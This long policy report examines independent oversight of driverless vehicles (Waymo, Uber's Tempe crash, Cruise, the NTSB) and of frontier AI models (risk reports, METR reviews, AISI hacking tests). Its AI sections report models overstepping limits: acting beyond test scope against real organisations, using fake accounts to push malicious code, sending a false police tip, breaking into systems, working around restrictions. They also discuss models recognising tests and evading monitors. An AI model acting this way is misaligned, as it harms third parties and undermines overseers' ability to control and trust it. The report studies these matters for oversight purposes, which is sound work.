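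The update corrected one cause of the vehicles passing school buses. Koopman says many of the videos show vehicles that did not visibly stop or even slow down, which does not fit Waymo's explanation. A remote worker's wrong answer does not fit it either. If there were several causes, the fix could have worked as intended while the violations continued. The useful indicator is therefore the rate at which vehicles pass stopped buses for any reason.

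The incident rate may have fallen after the fix, even though NHTSA states that most incidents came after it. The faulty release caused problems for about eight weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were ten incidents in those eight weeks and 15 in the next 24 school weeks. Sixty per cent would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had halved. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, so outsiders can't work out the actual rates. Even halving the rate would hardly be enough, since the law requires every vehicle to stop.

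Waymo could also have limited where its vehicles drove while it worked on the problem, as it did in April 2026. That month, an empty vehicle detected possibly impassable floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down but drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the company restricted driving the same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and it was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the report.

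Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses the same way, as outside its operating conditions. This would have restricted service more than avoiding floods, because the hours the district requested total more than eight every school day. Waymo could instead have followed Koopman's narrower suggestions of avoiding scheduled bus stops at the relevant times, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. The case for a temporary limit was strong, because children were at risk and two attempts at a fix were already in doubt.

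### When an update should reopen approval

An update should reopen approval if it changes a claim the authority relied on or invalidates important evidence for such a claim. The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide, because a short change can alter when a vehicle brakes. The rule might work as follows for the delivery fleet.

| Update | Effect on the safety case | Response |
|---|---|---|
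| New lock for the parcel compartment | None, if the vehicle drives identically in recorded scenes | The maker records the change |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Tests of the old detector no longer show how the new one performs | The authority reviews new evidence before release |
| Permission to drive in snow | New operating conditions and hazards | The authority reopens the approval |
| Urgent correction for late braking | A claim is already false | The maker restricts driving at once, and the authority reviews the correction before lifting the limit |

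Many countries that apply UN vehicle rules regulate software updates under UN Regulation No. 156. The maker needs an approved system for managing updates and must assess whether each one affects an approved feature. If it does, the maker goes back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. Other updates can go out without the authority's permission, so the authority relies heavily on the maker's assessment. The US federal government does not approve driving software, so there is no approval to revisit after an update, and NHTSA often learns of a problem only after an incident.

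A regulator with hundreds of updates to review could approve some kinds of change in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. The maker submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after release.

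Such a plan would suit routine retraining, but it could easily have allowed Waymo's August release too, because a better method of predicting other road users' behaviour sounds like a routine improvement. To catch the problem, the plan would have needed a test that checks whether the vehicle stays behind a school bus until the stop arm folds away. The maker should therefore retest all the important behaviour in its safety case, including behaviour that the update was not meant to change.

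Updates that each look unimportant can also add up. If each of the fleet's eight or nine updates a year changes the vehicle's response in 1% of recorded scenes, the software could respond differently in 8% or 9% of them by the end of the year. The authority should have the maker compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the authority approved.

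## Review by accident investigators and other outside bodies

The maker of the delivery fleet and the authority that approved it may both have contributed to a collision, so neither is ideal for investigating it. A reviewer who doesn't sell certificates or enforce rules has no past approval to defend and, unlike a paid auditor, no client to lose. Engineers may also speak more openly to someone who can't fine their employer.

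An outside reviewer can choose which questions to ask. If a self-driving van hit a pedestrian in the rain, the police would ask whether anyone broke the law, and the authority that approved the van would ask whether it met the terms of that approval. An investigator could also ask why the authority accepted braking tests done on a dry track.

### How the NTSB investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, makes no rules. According to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*, Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could examine a system whose regulators might be part of the problem. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, but only significant accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. Its managers usually decide right after an accident whether to investigate,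 but they sometimes take a case later, when another authority's investigation finds a safety problem. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes the stages of an investigation.

Each investigator leads a working group on one subject, such as the vehicle or the road. The groups also include people from organisations that the NTSB has designated as parties because it needs their expertise. NTSB's *The Party System* bars parties from sending lawyers and requires their staff to report to the NTSB during the investigation. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They may propose their own findings, which the NTSB publishes with the factual reports.

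The party system gives investigators quick access to people who can interpret a company's logs. It also lets the company with the most to lose help establish the facts, which is a weakness when nobody else understands the software. Publishing the factual reports reduces this weakness because outsiders can check them for omissions.

The board's members then vote on the probable cause at a public meeting, usually 12 to 24 months after the accident. A finding of probable cause doesn't assign legal fault, and American law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages. The board also issues recommendations but can't enforce them. The Department of Transportation must answer them in writing but doesn't have to follow them, as the Eno Center for Transportation, an American research group, points out.

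### Britain's planned inspectors

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to appoint inspectors who will look for the causes of incidents without assigning blame. They will be able to demand data, interview a witness before the police do, and search premises, normally with a warrant. Anyone who obstructs them could go to prison for up to two years.

The inspectors may investigate any incident that could have caused harm, even if it didn't. The delivery fleet hits a pedestrian once every four years on average, but in that time its vehicles brake late in front of ten. Inspectors can learn much more by examining all ten cases than by waiting for the collision.

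The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, describes a data firewall between the inspectors and the regulator, which penalises companies. The regulator could not obtain the inspectors' evidence and would have to collect its own. This duplicates some work, but without the firewall an engineer might reasonably fear that talking to an inspector could lead to a fine.

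The inspectors will be less separate from government than the NTSB, because they will be civil servants appointed by the minister who also authorises the vehicles. Britain's air, marine and rail investigators already operate as independent units within the same department, so the arrangement can work. However, the Act leaves any requirement to publish the inspectors' reports to later regulations. These sections of the Act are not yet in force.

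The inspectors will cover only authorised automated vehicles. In January 2024 the Department for Transport (2024) said it would not create a road investigation branch with a wider remit, but its *Road Safety Strategy* now promises one.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and it had one safety driver on board. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

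| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
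| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow gradually and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The safety driver starts to steer |

The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph). Its radar had first detected her when she was about 107 metres away. At 72 km/h, the car could have stopped in about 29 metres by braking at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed.

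The car failed to brake because of how its software predicted movement. The software gave most recognised objects a likely goal, such as following a lane, but crossing the road was not a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crossing. It also discarded an object's previous positions each time it reclassified the object, so it kept treating the woman as something that had just appeared, even though she walked steadily across the road for more than five seconds.

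Uber had good reason to expect such pedestrians. Its safety drivers told investigators that they met them routinely, and the drivers' training covered them. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

A second design decision removed the last chance to reduce the impact. To avoid violent reactions to false alarms, the software waited one second after detecting an emergency. If it could no longer prevent the collision, it slowed only gradually. Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to a little under 30 km/h, or somewhat more given the time brakes take to build up force. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar systems might interfere. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the crash on a track with an unmodified Volvo, which either missed the dummy or hit it at a much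 lower speed.

The design therefore relied on the safety driver, who was watching a television programme on her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no activity, and the streaming company's records showed the programme playing throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. The company had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had cut the crew from two people to one the autumn before the crash, and it rarely checked the video of its drivers. The board also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs, as contributing factors.

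In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. If the criminal case had been the only inquiry, the public might have learned little about the discarded tracking history.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, after an internal assessment and an external review. The new software kept each object's tracking history, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere and braked even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber also restored Volvo's emergency braking, put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention and set up a separate safety department. It limited tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and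 avoided the woman.

All this happened before the NTSB published its report, 20 months after the crash. The investigators had told the company about problems as they found them, so the review took effect sooner than the publication date suggests.

### The Cruise collision

In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The vehicle therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 6 metres. A mapping error contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the vehicle was already in the outermost lane.

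More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Officials might have missed it even with a good connection, as Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024) reports that two people familiar with the video considered the dragging easy to miss. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman.

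NHTSA received the complete video within hours, and the city's police, fire and transport departments discussed the dragging with Cruise. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless vehicles.

The next day Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. In its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission, the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Managers had concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the first impact, but the lawyers found the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

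Nine Cruise employees left in December 2023 over the company's response to the crash, and the chief executive had also left. In 2024 the utilities commission approved a penalty of $112,500, and NHTSA imposed one of $1.5 million because Cruise had left the dragging out of its crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions. The suspension probably hurt the company more than the fines did. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

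Quinn Emanuel's review does not meet Koopman's definition of independence, because the firm's clients were the companies under examination. Those clients also set the review's scope, which excluded the safety of the vehicles. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, although the main dispute was over what regulators had seen and heard. They could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had watched. Cruise did not publish the report entirely by choice, since a judge had directed the company to file it.

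The review is still valuable because Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents, which few outsiders would get. A reader can trust its damaging findings more than its favourable ones, since a company has little reason to pay for false criticism of itself. The finding about intent is compatible with the later criminal admission if it applies only to the spoken briefings and not to the written report to NHTSA, but a reader who saw only the headline conclusion could easily have thought it cleared the company.

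### Review before release and Shneiderman's scheme

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona have a group of experts examine each company's plan for managing risk before allowing the company to test automated vehicles. Such a group could have asked Uber how its software would respond to someone crossing the road between junctions.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who co-wrote the proposal for independent AI audits, treats this kind of review as part of a wider scheme. The scheme covers engineering teams' practices, such as testing and keeping audit trails; a safety culture in which managers encourage staff to report failures and near misses; and independent oversight by regulators, auditors, insurers, campaign groups and professional bodies. In a 2016 article, he divided independent oversight by when it happens. The table applies his division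 to Uber.

| Oversight | When it happens | What it could have found at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Planning oversight | Before release or a major change | The software did not expect people to cross between junctions |
| Continuous monitoring | During use | Safety drivers were looking at their phones |
| Retrospective review | After a failure | Both problems, but only after a death |

Independent oversight depends on companies disclosing what they know, as the Cruise case shows. Cruise's engineers had a record of the dragging within hours, but its managers did not make sure that every regulator heard about it. Someone would also have to give the overseers Shneiderman lists access to the evidence and the authority to demand changes. He has proposed a national algorithms safety board, modelled partly on the NTSB.

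Other industries already have standing review boards. In the United States, a statutory committee of outside experts has reviewed applications for nuclear reactors since 1957 and publishes its advice, which the regulator can reject. A board that meets for years can notice a gradual decline that a single accident investigation might miss, but its warnings help only if people act on them. In April 2002, the departing chairman of NASA's safety panel told Congress that he had never been so worried about the space shuttle. Ten months later, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up, killing its crew of seven. He had been worried about neglected long-term investment, not the foam that damaged the wing, so acting on his warning might not have saved them.

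Outside researchers can find safety problems without having an official role. In 2014 a team at West Virginia University published measurements of Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads, which showed far more pollution than official laboratory tests did. The company later admitted that its software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. The team could take these measurements because diesel cars are easy to obtain. Outsiders can't buy a robotaxi and fit instruments to it, so they have to film from the street, as cameras on Austin school buses did, or rely on what the company releases. Outside evaluators of AI models similarly depend on developers for access.

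### How often anyone follows the recommendations

The NTSB has made about 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. That is a high rate for a body that can't compel anyone to act, but it counts a request to send out a newsletter the same as a request for a new federal standard. The board can also close a recommendation that nobody has followed. Of eight it closed in 2019, six had satisfactory responses, one did not, and a newer recommendation replaced the other (ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* (2019)).

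The record on automated vehicles is weaker. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for the Tempe recommendations to Uber and to the association of state licensing agencies. The recommendation that Uber finish its safety management system closed in April 2024, more than three years after Uber had sold its self-driving business. The list gives no closing date for the two most important recommendations to NHTSA, which were to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing and to evaluate those assessments. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* confirms that the assessments are still voluntary and that NHTSA doesn't evaluate them.

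Some refusals to adopt NTSB recommendations are reasonable, so full adoption would not be a sensible target. The Eno Center notes that many refusals relate to cost, and that federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of a safety rule, while the NTSB does not have to.

An agency that refuses a recommendation may still take up the issue later. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system, for safety defects. NHTSA (2020) asked the board to close the recommendation as "Reconsidered". The following year NHTSA opened an Autopilot investigation after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. The recommendation may have had little to do with these actions, but the NTSB had raised the right question more than a year before the investigation opened.

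### What aviation's record supports

Supporters of independent investigation often point to aviation. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash for almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025. Investigators deserve some of the credit, but engines, warning systems, weather forecasts and pilot training also improved, and nobody has separated the effects. The record is therefore evidence for the whole safety system rather than for investigators alone. In that system, investigators examine every accident, aircraft carry protected recorders, pilots report near misses in confidence and a regulator can order changes to every aircraft of a type.

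The NTSB investigates a far smaller share of road crashes than of aviation accidents. Its web pages give different totals for the accidents it investigates outside aviation, from about 60 to about 500 a year. Even the higher figure, which includes accidents on railways, ships and pipelines, is less than one for every 10,000 road crashes that American police record.

Aviation also shows that warnings can fail to prevent accidents. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, seven months before Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first crash. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that existing records, which nobody had acted on in time, showed 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within about 1.9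 km horizontally and 120 metres vertically.

A warning about a driverless fleet can take effect within days because the vehicles share software. For that to happen, investigators would have to tell the company and the regulator about a dangerous fault as soon as they find it, and the regulator would have to be able to restrict the fleet before the final report.

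## Establishing the safety of general-purpose AI models

The maker of the delivery fleet can describe a district, a speed limit and a job, then count how often its vans brake late. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose AI model before release. The same model might write letters to the fleet's customers, repair a bank's software and tutor a child. The model also has no boundary like the fleet's district. Its developer can forbid certain uses, but people can type whatever they like. A model that works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools, can act on any website or computer it can reach.

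Accident records help little because the worst harms that regulators fear, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help or a developer's permanent loss of control over its own system, have no history from which to calculate a rate. Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for about four years. By the 3/n rule, the absence of such a disaster in that time excludes only rates above about three disasters every four years, and the early models could do far less than today's. General-purpose models also have no human benchmark like the careful and competent driver with whom automated vehicles are compared.

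Abilities also change sharply from one release to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced systems. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had completed all the steps for the first time, in three of ten attempts. By November a newer model succeeded on a much harder network in every attempt.

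### Thresholds, evaluations and risk reports

Developers can't measure how often a model will cause a disaster, so they ask what it could do at its worst. A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger precautions. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. While its Astra model was still in development, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level and had stepped up testing of its safeguards. It makes sense to take precautions before a model is proven to have such an ability, because the first proof might be a real attack.

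Companies write these thresholds themselves and can change them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The maker of the vans also sets its own acceptance criteria, but an approval authority can reject them.

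Testers give a model hard tasks before release to find out whether it has reached a threshold. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had completed. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and limited information from Anthropic.

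A company risk report uses such results in an argument, and is the closest thing to a safety case that most developers publish. In October 2025 Anthropic issued a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. They judged the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

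The next report, published in February 2026, received a less favorable review. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The models had become too capable for some of the tests to be informative, and part of the case relied on a survey of 16 employees.

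### Cannot, prevented, or would not

A safety case for a general-purpose model can be an argument that the model cannot cause a particular harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not attempt it.

| Argument | Evidence needed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot cause the harm | Failure at tasks easier than the harmful one, after testers have tried hard to get its best performance | Better tools, more attempts or a newer version |
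| Safeguards prevent the harm | Skilled attacks on the safeguards, and proof that they cover every route to the model | A gap in coverage, or an attack nobody tried |
| The model would not attempt the harm | Behaviour in realistic situations, records of training and study of the model's internal workings | Different behaviour when the model recognises a test |

The simplest safety argument to check is that a model is unable to cause serious harm. For example, if it can't break into a badly defended network, it almost certainly can't break into a well-defended one. But this argument stops holding as models improve, and testers can easily underestimate a model by giving it too little time or poor tools.

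Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access and monitors that watch what agents do. If testers try 1,000 times to get past a filter and fail every time, the result excludes a success rate above 0.3% for the kinds of attack they tried, but a determined attacker can make thousands of attempts and invent new kinds. The filter also has to be switched on, and testing the filter itself would not reveal that it was off. A commentary on security matters, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

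It is hardest to show that a model would not attempt something. If a model handles a billion tasks a year, a developer that wants to rule out more than one serious attempt at harm a year would need to run three billion test tasks without seeing any such attempt. The tests would also have to resemble real work closely enough to produce the same behaviour.

A small number of test runs can miss even common behaviour. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the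 model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. At that rate of nine in 43, a tester who made five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

Newer models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be improved training, or the models could be recognising that they are being tested. The better behaviour is good evidence about real use only if it comes from improved training. Volkswagen's diesel cars were built to detect emissions tests, and outsiders exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for a model is monitoring its real work, which only the developer and its customers can see.

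The arguments can also fail together. If a model becomes better at hacking, the argument that it can't do harm is weaker, and the model may also be better at evading the monitors.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document in which it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this part of the case on eight claims, which use all three arguments. Among other things, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that its precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

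Four lines of evidence support the claim about undetected misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of the finished models. If each line alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five, and the four were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625. But if all four relied on tests that a misaligned model could recognise, together they might be little stronger than one alone. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

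In October, three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave an outside opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They saw material that the public didn't, but Anthropic had selected it for its own argument. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR says the company's comments led to minor changes but didn't alter any of the conclusions.

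METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July 2026 was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

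The agreement on "low" is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR accepted the argument from inability, which weakens as models become more capable, and doubted that the other two arguments could yet replace it. The assessor of the delivery vans would be in a similar position if the vans were safe mainly because they couldn't go faster than 20 km/h, and the maker planned to double their top speed every few months.

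A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much wider access to Anthropic's private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, 16 weeks after that date. By then, the delivery fleet would have had two or three new versions of its software.

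### A government test of hacking ability

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier networks, AISI had planted a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026.

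| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78% under the test conditions. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released model. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. More runs with the same error would not show how much it mattered. AISI would have to correct the error and repeat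 the test.

Even so, the result is strong evidence of what the models can do. AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as Critical. OpenAI can therefore hardly argue that the models are incapable of serious cyberattacks, so the case for releasing them depends on safeguards that this test deliberately left out. An assessor would want those safeguards tested separately and with equal effort.

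AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, but the results became public about two weeks after the release. AISI can inform a company's decision to release a model, but it has no legal power to block the release.

### How long incidents stay hidden

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

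In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". People who receive a false tip may never learn that it came from a model, so they depend on the developer to search its records.

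Searches of test transcripts can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The scan overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January. Staff found that set seven months later, in August, while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator whose request seems to have contributed to the discovery.

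Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is a useful check, but finding all four rules out only a detection rate below about 47%, at 95% confidence. Other incidents may also be harder to recognise than the known ones. Using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct raises the problem of common causes too, because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the system it reviews.

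OpenAI also appears to have been slow to disclose an incident. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) reports that the company's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks, and that OpenAI apparently knew many months before this became public.

A strict reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay between an incident and its report. Deadlines usually run from the day a company learns of an incident, so a company that rarely searches its records can meet every deadline. A regulator could instead require regular searches, and plant a few artificial incidents in the records to see how many the company finds.

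### Publishing, testing and permission

A law can require a developer to publish information, undergo testing or wait for permission. Most of the laws in force by December 2026 require developers to publish information.

| Rules | Publishing and reporting | Testing | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, and reports of serious incidents to the authorities | The developer must test, and the Commission may | Not required, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
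| California | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and notice of critical incidents | No outside test required | Not required |
| New York, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and notice of incidents within 72 hours | No outside test required | Not required |
| US federal framework | None | Voluntary | Not required on paper |

The EU's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have had to evaluate these models and reduce their risks since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

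A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it send the Commission a safety report on each such model. They normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Following the code is a recognised way to show compliance while there is no harmonised standard.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Act would cover a model once it is on sale, but not harm it caused during testing before then.

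California's law has applied since January 2026. A large developer must state in its report how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to hire any. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip to the police would probably fall outside it.

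Federal policy is less clear than the written rules suggest. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October, Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, described the result as a de facto licensing system. Developers can't know what evidence would be enough, because nobody has published the criteria for refusal.

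Three proposals in Congress would put a system of this kind into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

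Requiring permission gives the regulator the most power but also requires it to know the most. An official who must approve a model needs a rule for when to refuse. METR could describe Anthropic's report as inadequate and still guess that the risk was low, but an approval authority would have to decide which of those findings should determine whether it approves the model.

### Proposals for auditing the laboratories

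In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. The journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that it had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

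METR had already assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies that develop them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American federal agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency have since issued voluntary guidance recommending independent testing and better isolation of test environments.

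**Secrecy.** Anthropic can't veto METR's report but can remove confidential information from it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers can't check the reasoning.

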